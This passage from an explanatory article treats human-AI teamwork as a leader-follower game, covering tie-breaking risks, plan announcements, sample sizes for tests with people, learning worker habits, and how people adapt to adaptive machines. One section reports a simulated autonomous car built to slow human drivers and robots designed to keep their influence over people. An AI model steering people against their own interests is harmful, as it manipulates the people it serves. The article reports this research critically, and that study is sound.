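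A few plays suggest that people can make mistakes when they expect a convention that the AI doesn't share. Experienced players sometimes play a card that no hint has pointed to, because they infer from their partner's behaviour that it is safe. In human pairs, 22 per cent of these plays failed, fewer than the predicted 69 per cent. With an AI partner, 84 per cent failed, more than the predicted 72 per cent. The people playing with an AI may have seen a signal where there was none, although the failure rates alone are not proof.

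AIs can develop their own conventions. Fukushima and colleagues also examined a series of agents trained to read more and more into each other's actions. At the highest level, the cards they played failed only 2.4 per cent of the time, compared with a predicted 24.1 per cent. The agents' actions carried information beyond the literal content of the hints, but the result doesn't show that a person would understand it.

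### Announcing, asking and moving first

A teammate can do something that would be pointless with most opponents, which is to tell the other party the plan. If the AI announces that the helper will be at B, the worker's only best response is to go to A, and output is 10. The most that an announcement can be worth is the difference between 10 and what the AI could expect by silently making its best guess:

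| Chance that the worker goes to A | AI's best silent choice | Expected output | Most an announcement is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| 50% | A | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 62.5% | either | 6.25 | 3.75 |
| 80% | B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 95% | B | 9.5 | 0.5 |

The AI should therefore speak up when it is unsure what the worker will do and a mismatch would seriously hurt the result, and keep quiet when a convention already works.

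The content of the AI's announcement also matters. In Fukushima and colleagues' data, Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across a player's hand than the other two AIs' hints did. Yet people's plays made straight after a hint from Outer failed 31 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent after a hint from Full or Intentional. The better partners chose hints that made the person's next move clear. At the two stations, "I'll be at B, so please take A" is likely to work better than a detailed report on both stations.

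Asking is more useful when the person may have a preference. Suppose half of workers would rather be at A and half at B, and the designer values getting this right at 0.5 units of output. An announcement gives the worker the station they like less half the time, which loses 0.25 units on average. Asking avoids that loss, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces output by less than 0.25 units more than an announcement does. As a compromise, the AI can say that the helper will be at B unless the worker objects, so that only workers who mind have to reply. But the AI shouldn't take silence as proof of a preference, since people often leave things as they are when a decision is difficult.

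Every message also interrupts someone. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) found that people finished an office task faster when they were interrupted, and did it just as well, but reported more stress, frustration and effort. A designer who measures only output could miss this strain. But people also lose time working out an unspoken plan, which may partly explain why Bhambri and colleagues' participants took twice as long without a fixed one. None of these studies compared an AI that announces its plan with the same AI working silently, so a designer would have to measure both the strain and the lost time in the actual task.

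The AI can avoid interrupting the person by moving first, early enough for them to see where it is going. Suppose the worker reads the helper's direction correctly nine times in ten. Expected output is then 9.0 if the helper heads for B and 9.4 if it heads for A, because their work is still worth 4 if the worker misreads the helper and both end up at A. When several plans are equally good, the AI should lean towards the one that does least harm if the person misunderstands. If the worker has to wait half an hour of an eight-hour day to see where the helper goes, 9.4 falls to about 8.8, still well above the 7.0 from a silent guess. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) takes the idea further and trains AIs to steer their teams towards a good way of working instead of only adapting to them. A designer who does this needs to make sure the AI doesn't steer people away from a plan they prefer.

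The benefit of settling a plan can last much longer than the interruption. If the helper and the worker each choose a station at random every day until they choose different ones, they waste one day on average and lose about 8 units of output. If the worker knows that the helper will always stay at A, the worker can move after a bad first day, and the average loss falls to 3. One announcement on the first morning avoids that loss too. Once the worker goes to the agreed station out of habit, the AI needs to speak only when the plan changes.

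## Testing a policy with people and correcting it in use

After choosing a schedule, a designer still has to find out how much its output depends on how people break ties. A computer can do part of this work, but the rest requires tests with people. These tests continue after the AI is in use, because workers form habits, drop them and react to the AI.

### Recomputing the payoff with the policy fixed

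A tie-breaking audit keeps the policy fixed, recalculates its payoff under each rule the person might use to break ties, and reports the best, worst and expected results. If the AI instead finds a new schedule for each assumption, its payoff can come arbitrarily close to 7.6 under both the optimistic and the pessimistic one, so ties appear harmless. With the schedule fixed at 0.40, the payoff is 7.6 under the optimistic assumption and 0.8 under the pessimistic one.

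| Share of time at A | Best tied response | Worst tied response | Coin toss between tied responses | Worst response within 0.1 | Expected, worker with a precision of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.400 | 7.60 | 0.80 | 4.20 | 0.80 | 4.20 |
| 0.401 | 7.59 | 7.59 | 7.59 | 0.80 | 4.24 |
| 0.420 | 7.48 | 7.48 | 7.48 | 7.48 | 4.97 |
| 0.526 | 6.84 | 6.84 | 6.84 | 6.84 | 6.61 |

An audit that covers only exact ties would pass the schedule of 0.401, which is nearly as fragile as 0.400, so the last two columns are worth the extra work. For a task with many steps, the designer can rerun one simulation several times, changing only how the simulated person breaks ties.

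### Testing people where the tie occurs

Average scores can hide a harmful tie. Suppose the AI's schedule reaches a tie one day in fifty, and the worker then picks B half the time. Each time that happens, the day's output falls by 6.8, but average daily output falls by only about 0.07. A 100-day trial has a 37 per cent chance of including no such day.

Knott and Carroll (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, recommend using unit tests, as software engineers do. The designer looks for unusual situations and unusual partner behaviour, and writes a separate test for each. They built such tests for *Overcooked* and used them to compare three ways of making agents more robust. The tests revealed effects that the average score generally did not. To test ties this way, a designer would put people directly into the tied situation and record what they pick, instead of waiting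 for the situation to come up.

Most current studies with people compare training methods, which calls for a different design. In the *Overcooked* study by Zhang and colleagues, each participant played one short game with each of six methods. The researchers randomly drew one of eight separately trained copies of the agent for each game, so each copy played with about nine people, or four or five in each kitchen. This is a sensible way to average out differences between copies, but a company deploys one copy, with its own conventions. One short game with each agent also can't show how a person's habits develop. The questionnaire included a useful item for finding mismatched plans, on whether the agent "frequently got in my way".

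### How many picks the test needs

To justify staying at $x=0.4$ instead of 0.42, a test has to show that the worker picks A more often than the break-even rate of 98.2 per cent, or more precisely $q_0=1-0.12/6.8\approx 0.98235$. If the true rate were exactly $q_0$, the chance of $n$ independent picks of A in a row would be $q_0^n$. For 95 per cent confidence, this chance has to be at most 0.05:

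$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln q_0}\approx 168.3$$

The designer therefore needs 169 picks without a B. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the tolerable error rate and gives 170. Medical researchers face the same problem when a small trial produces no side effects, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that works for any confidence level. For 99 per cent confidence, the designer would need 259 picks.

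A test that allows no exceptions often fails good workers. The table shows how many picks the test needs if it allows a few picks of B, and how often a worker would pass.

| Picks of B allowed | Picks needed | Chance of passing if the worker picks A 99% of the time | Chance of passing at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 169 | 18% | 84% |
| 1 | 267 | 25% | 97% |
| 2 | 355 | 31% | 99% |

The designer has to choose a row before starting the test. If they plan for 169 picks, see one B and then extend the test to 267, the worker gets two chances to pass, so the risk of a wrong pass rises above 5 per cent.

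Even a worker who picks A 99 per cent of the time raises average output by only 0.05 a day if the AI stays at 0.40. With the costly bonus considered earlier, which had a threshold of about 85 per cent, 19 picks of A in a row would be enough.

### Repeated picks by one person

The calculation assumes that picks are independent, but repeated picks by one person usually aren't. Wolf and Schütz (2019), in *Choice-induced inter-trial inhibition is modulated by idiosyncratic choice-consistency*, had 32 people look at one of two dots, left or right, for a small reward. When both dots paid the same, 28 of the 32 kept the same favourite side across two separate blocks of trials. On average, people chose their favourite side 71 per cent of the time.

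Suppose 95 per cent of workers always pick A at the tie and 5 per cent always pick B. Average output at $x=0.4$ would then be 7.26, less than the 7.48 at 0.42, so the AI should move to 0.42. If the designer tests ten workers 17 times each, there is a 60 per cent chance that all 170 picks are A. With 169 different workers, the chance that they all pick A is less than one in 5,000. Because each worker always makes the same pick, testing ten workers provides only ten observations, which can show only that more than 74 per cent of workers pick A.

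Medical surveys run into the same difficulty when they sample many patients from each practice. As *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains, the effective sample size approaches the number of groups as the members of each group become more alike. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction, which multiplies the required sample by

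$$1+\rho\,(m-1)$$

where $m$ is the number of observations per group and $\rho$ runs from 0, when members of a group are no more alike than strangers, to 1, when they are identical. If left and right are equally popular overall, Wolf and Schütz's figures suggest a $\rho$ of roughly 0.2. With 17 picks per worker, the designer would then need about 710 picks from 42 workers. The formula is only approximate for a test that allows no exceptions, so the safest plan is to take one pick from each of many workers.

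If the AI will only ever help one worker, a clean record describes that worker's present habit, which may not last.

### Learning one worker's habit

An AI can also estimate the habit as it goes along. Suppose it starts out treating every value of $q$ as equally likely. After $a$ picks of A and $b$ picks of B at the tie, it expects the next pick to be A with probability

$$\frac{a+1}{a+b+2}$$

After 55 picks of A in a row, this estimate passes 98.2 per cent, so an AI that maximises expected output would stay at the tie. It needs fewer picks than the 169 in the test because it doesn't require 95 per cent confidence. But it has to choose the tie to learn anything, and each time it risks 6.68 units of output for a possible gain of 0.12, so one bad day cancels the gains from nearly 56 good ones. If the tie comes up once a month, 55 observations take more than four years.

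Learning the worker's habit is far more useful when the AI can't avoid the tie. In the variant where the helper and the worker each choose a station without seeing the other's choice, the AI should send the helper to B if the worker goes to A more than 62.5 per cent of the time. By the formula above, seeing the worker at A once is enough for the AI to choose B. Seeing the worker there seven days in a row gives 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is above 62.5 per cent, if the days are independent.

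Habits do change, however. In *Adaptive Choice Biases in Mice and Humans*, Treviño, Medina-Coss y León and Haro (2020) studied how mice and people choose between two sides that bring the same reward. Their biases were stable enough across days to identify individuals, but also depended on recent choices and rewards. When the researchers rewarded alternating between sides or repeatedly choosing one, both species adapted.

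A long record can make an AI slow to correct its plan when a worker's habits change. Suppose the worker in the variant goes to A for 100 days and then always goes to B. An AI that weights every day equally keeps sending the helper to B for another 60 days, with zero output each day. An AI that looks only at the last ten days changes its plan after four. But a shorter record is more easily skewed by chance. If a worker chooses at random and picks A 80 per cent of the time, any given ten-day record has a 12 per cent chance of pointing to the wrong plan. After two or three unexpected choices, asking the worker what has changed is probably better than following either rule.

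### Learning payoffs from responses

So far the AI has known what the worker's options are worth and has only had to learn the worker's habit. When it doesn't know the payoffs, it has to infer them from the worker's responses, and the worker's mistakes help. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022) show in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* that a leader can recover the payoffs of a logit follower, who sometimes makes mistakes, up to changes that don't affect behaviour. The leader does this by observing the follower's response probabilities under as many well-chosen commitments as the leader has actions.

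The helper has two actions, so two schedules are enough. A worker with a precision of 5 goes to A with probability 7.6 per cent at $x=0.3$ and 92.4 per cent at $x=0.5$. The logarithms of the odds are −2.5 and 2.5. If help is worth $v$ at A and $w$ at B, then

$$5\,(0.3v-0.7w)=-2.5,\qquad 5\,(0.5v-0.5w)=2.5$$

and the solution is $v=3$, $w=2$. In practice, the AI sees picks, not probabilities, and has to estimate them. By Wu and colleagues' formula, halving the error takes about four times as many picks.

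With this method, the AI can mistake a habit for a payoff. At an exact tie, a worker who picks A 71 per cent of the time would seem to prefer it by about 0.18. Changing the schedule can't separate the two explanations, because a constant bias towards A has the same effect on the odds as raising the value of help at A and lowering it at B by the same amount. If the bias comes from where A appears on the screen, swapping the stations on the display would reveal it. The AI can skip this test if it only needs to predict the worker and the display will stay the same.

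A worker who always chooses the best response reveals less, because the AI learns only where the choice changes. The AI can find that point, where the worker's options are tied, by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range. Eight tests locate it to within 0.004.

Ties cause trouble in larger games. Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, point out that the leading earlier algorithm tested the corners of each region of commitments, where ties are common, and assumed that the follower would break them in the way the algorithm required. Their algorithm tests a point slightly inside the region. Any best response at a point close enough to the corner is also a best response at the corner. At the two stations, the AI would test 0.401 to learn whether A is a best response at 0.4. With a real worker, it should test a schedule further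 away, such as 0.45.

Learning becomes much harder when different people respond on different days and the leader doesn't know who they are. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) constructs games in which the leader earns something only if its commitment falls in one small region. Followers respond identically everywhere else, so their responses don't help the leader find that region. In the worst case, the leader's total loss compared with the best commitment grows exponentially with the number of digits needed to write down the followers' payoffs. If the leader also learns which type of follower it faced after each round, its total loss grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds. These games are extreme, but recording who made each pick is easy, and an AI that serves several workers should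 do it.

### When people adapt to the AI

A worker may also change their behaviour in response to the AI. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) reports three online experiments with 20 people each. Participants moved a cursor from side to side to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height also depended on the hidden action of a machine, which had a different quantity to minimise.

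In the first experiment, the machine adjusted its action during each 40-second trial at one of seven speeds. When it kept its action fixed, people settled near the Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing alone. When it responded instantly, people in effect became the leader and moved to the action that was best for them given how the machine would respond.

In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people reacted to a small change in its rule for responding to them, then chose the best rule given that estimate. In the third, it tried two slightly different rules and moved towards whichever lowered its own cost. It repeated the process ten times in each experiment. The table gives the predicted outcomes, with costs calculated from the paper's formulas.

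| Machine's method | Person's predicted action | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed action | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Instant response | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Best rule given an estimate of the person | 0.28 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Gradual change of rule to lower its own cost | 0.00 | 0.096 | 0.000 |

People's actions moved as predicted in the first and third experiments. In the second, the machine's rule shifted significantly towards the prediction, but people's actions did not. The machine that modelled the person and responded optimally did worse for itself than one that simply reacted, because people adapted to its responses. The machine in the third experiment reached its own optimum without estimating people's costs, even though people kept making the best choice available to them. The experiments were single sessions of about ten minutes. Each person had one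 best response at any moment, so the results concern adaptation rather than ties.

Later work suggests that the information shown to people also matters. Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, tested groups of 30 people and again found that faster adaptation by the AI moved people from the Nash equilibrium towards leading. Faster adaptation also lowered people's costs, while the AI's stayed about the same. Showing people the costs of nearby actions moved them back towards the Nash equilibrium, perhaps because the display treated the AI's action as fixed. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025) presents an algorithm that steers a repeated game to the outcome that is best for the person, the opposite of the machine's aim in Chasnov and colleagues' third experiment.

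People can also learn to resist a leader. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, had people share simulated roads with an autonomous car 36 times. The car treated each meeting as a new Stackelberg game and tried to slow the person down. The 45 online participants passed the car significantly more often in their last meetings than in their first, except at roundabouts, where they had rarely yielded to begin with. Ten people who used a steering wheel also got further along the road by the end. The main test for these ten drivers counts each driver once per type of road, as if they were 30 people, but separate tests for each type of road avoid this problem and still show a significant change.

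Sagheb and colleagues propose modelling how the robot's actions today will change the person's behaviour later. In two further studies, with 11 and 20 people, robots that did this kept their influence better over more than 25 meetings. But the car in the first study was programmed to seek something that drivers had good reason to refuse. A designer who sees workers resisting should check whether the schedule is bad for them before looking for ways to keep influencing them.

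In the two-station example, the AI's own learning can cause resistance. Suppose the AI raises $x$ by 0.02 whenever the worker goes to B. At $x=0.42$, the worker gets 0.10 less from a day at B than from a day at A, but going to B adds 0.06 to the value of every later day at A. Two later days at A are enough to leave the worker better off, while the AI loses 6.64 on the day at B and 0.12 on every day after. To avoid teaching workers to refuse, the AI can keep the schedule fixed for a set period and base changes on many workers' choices, so that no single choice brings a reward.

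### Signs of failure and repairs

A sudden drop in payoff after a tiny change, such as moving $x$ from 0.400 to 0.399, is the clearest sign that a plan leaves the human indifferent between responses. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* says this kind of jump is why programs for such problems are "numerically delicate".

Rounding can prevent a program from detecting the tie. In standard computer arithmetic, $3\times 0.4$ comes out as 1.2000000000000002 and $2\times(1-0.4)$ as 1.2. A program that checks for exact equality therefore finds no tie at $x=0.4$ and forecasts 7.6. If someone multiplies the worker's payoffs by 100, both values come out as exactly 120, and the forecast then depends on list order.

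| Sign | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff drops sharply after a tiny change in the policy or payoffs | The plan sits on a tie | Add a margin or compute a δ-robust plan |
| Forecast changes when someone reorders the actions or rescales the payoffs | List order or rounding breaks the tie | List all responses within a tolerance and state the tie-breaking rule |
| Separately trained copies do well alone but badly together | Each copy has learned its own convention | Relabel interchangeable options in training, or announce the plan |
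| Picks are evenly split overall, but each worker is consistent | Workers have different payoffs or habits | Keep a separate record for each worker |
| Output is below the forecast from the first day | People are less precise than assumed, or the payoffs are wrong | Measure picks at several margins and refit the model |
| Output starts well and then falls | A habit has changed, or people have adapted | Give recent picks more weight and stop rewarding refusals |

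After a repair, the designer should run the audit again with a slightly larger $\delta$. Gan and colleagues proved a limit on how much the leader loses by being robust, but it applies only if the leader recomputes its plan for each $\delta$. A fixed schedule of 0.42 guarantees 7.48 for $\delta=0.1$ but only 0.84 for $\delta=0.11$, because the optimiser has again stopped exactly at the boundary. A schedule of 0.45 guarantees 7.30 for any $\delta$ up to 0.25, so the guarantee holds within that range even if the designer has misjudged how small a difference workers notice.
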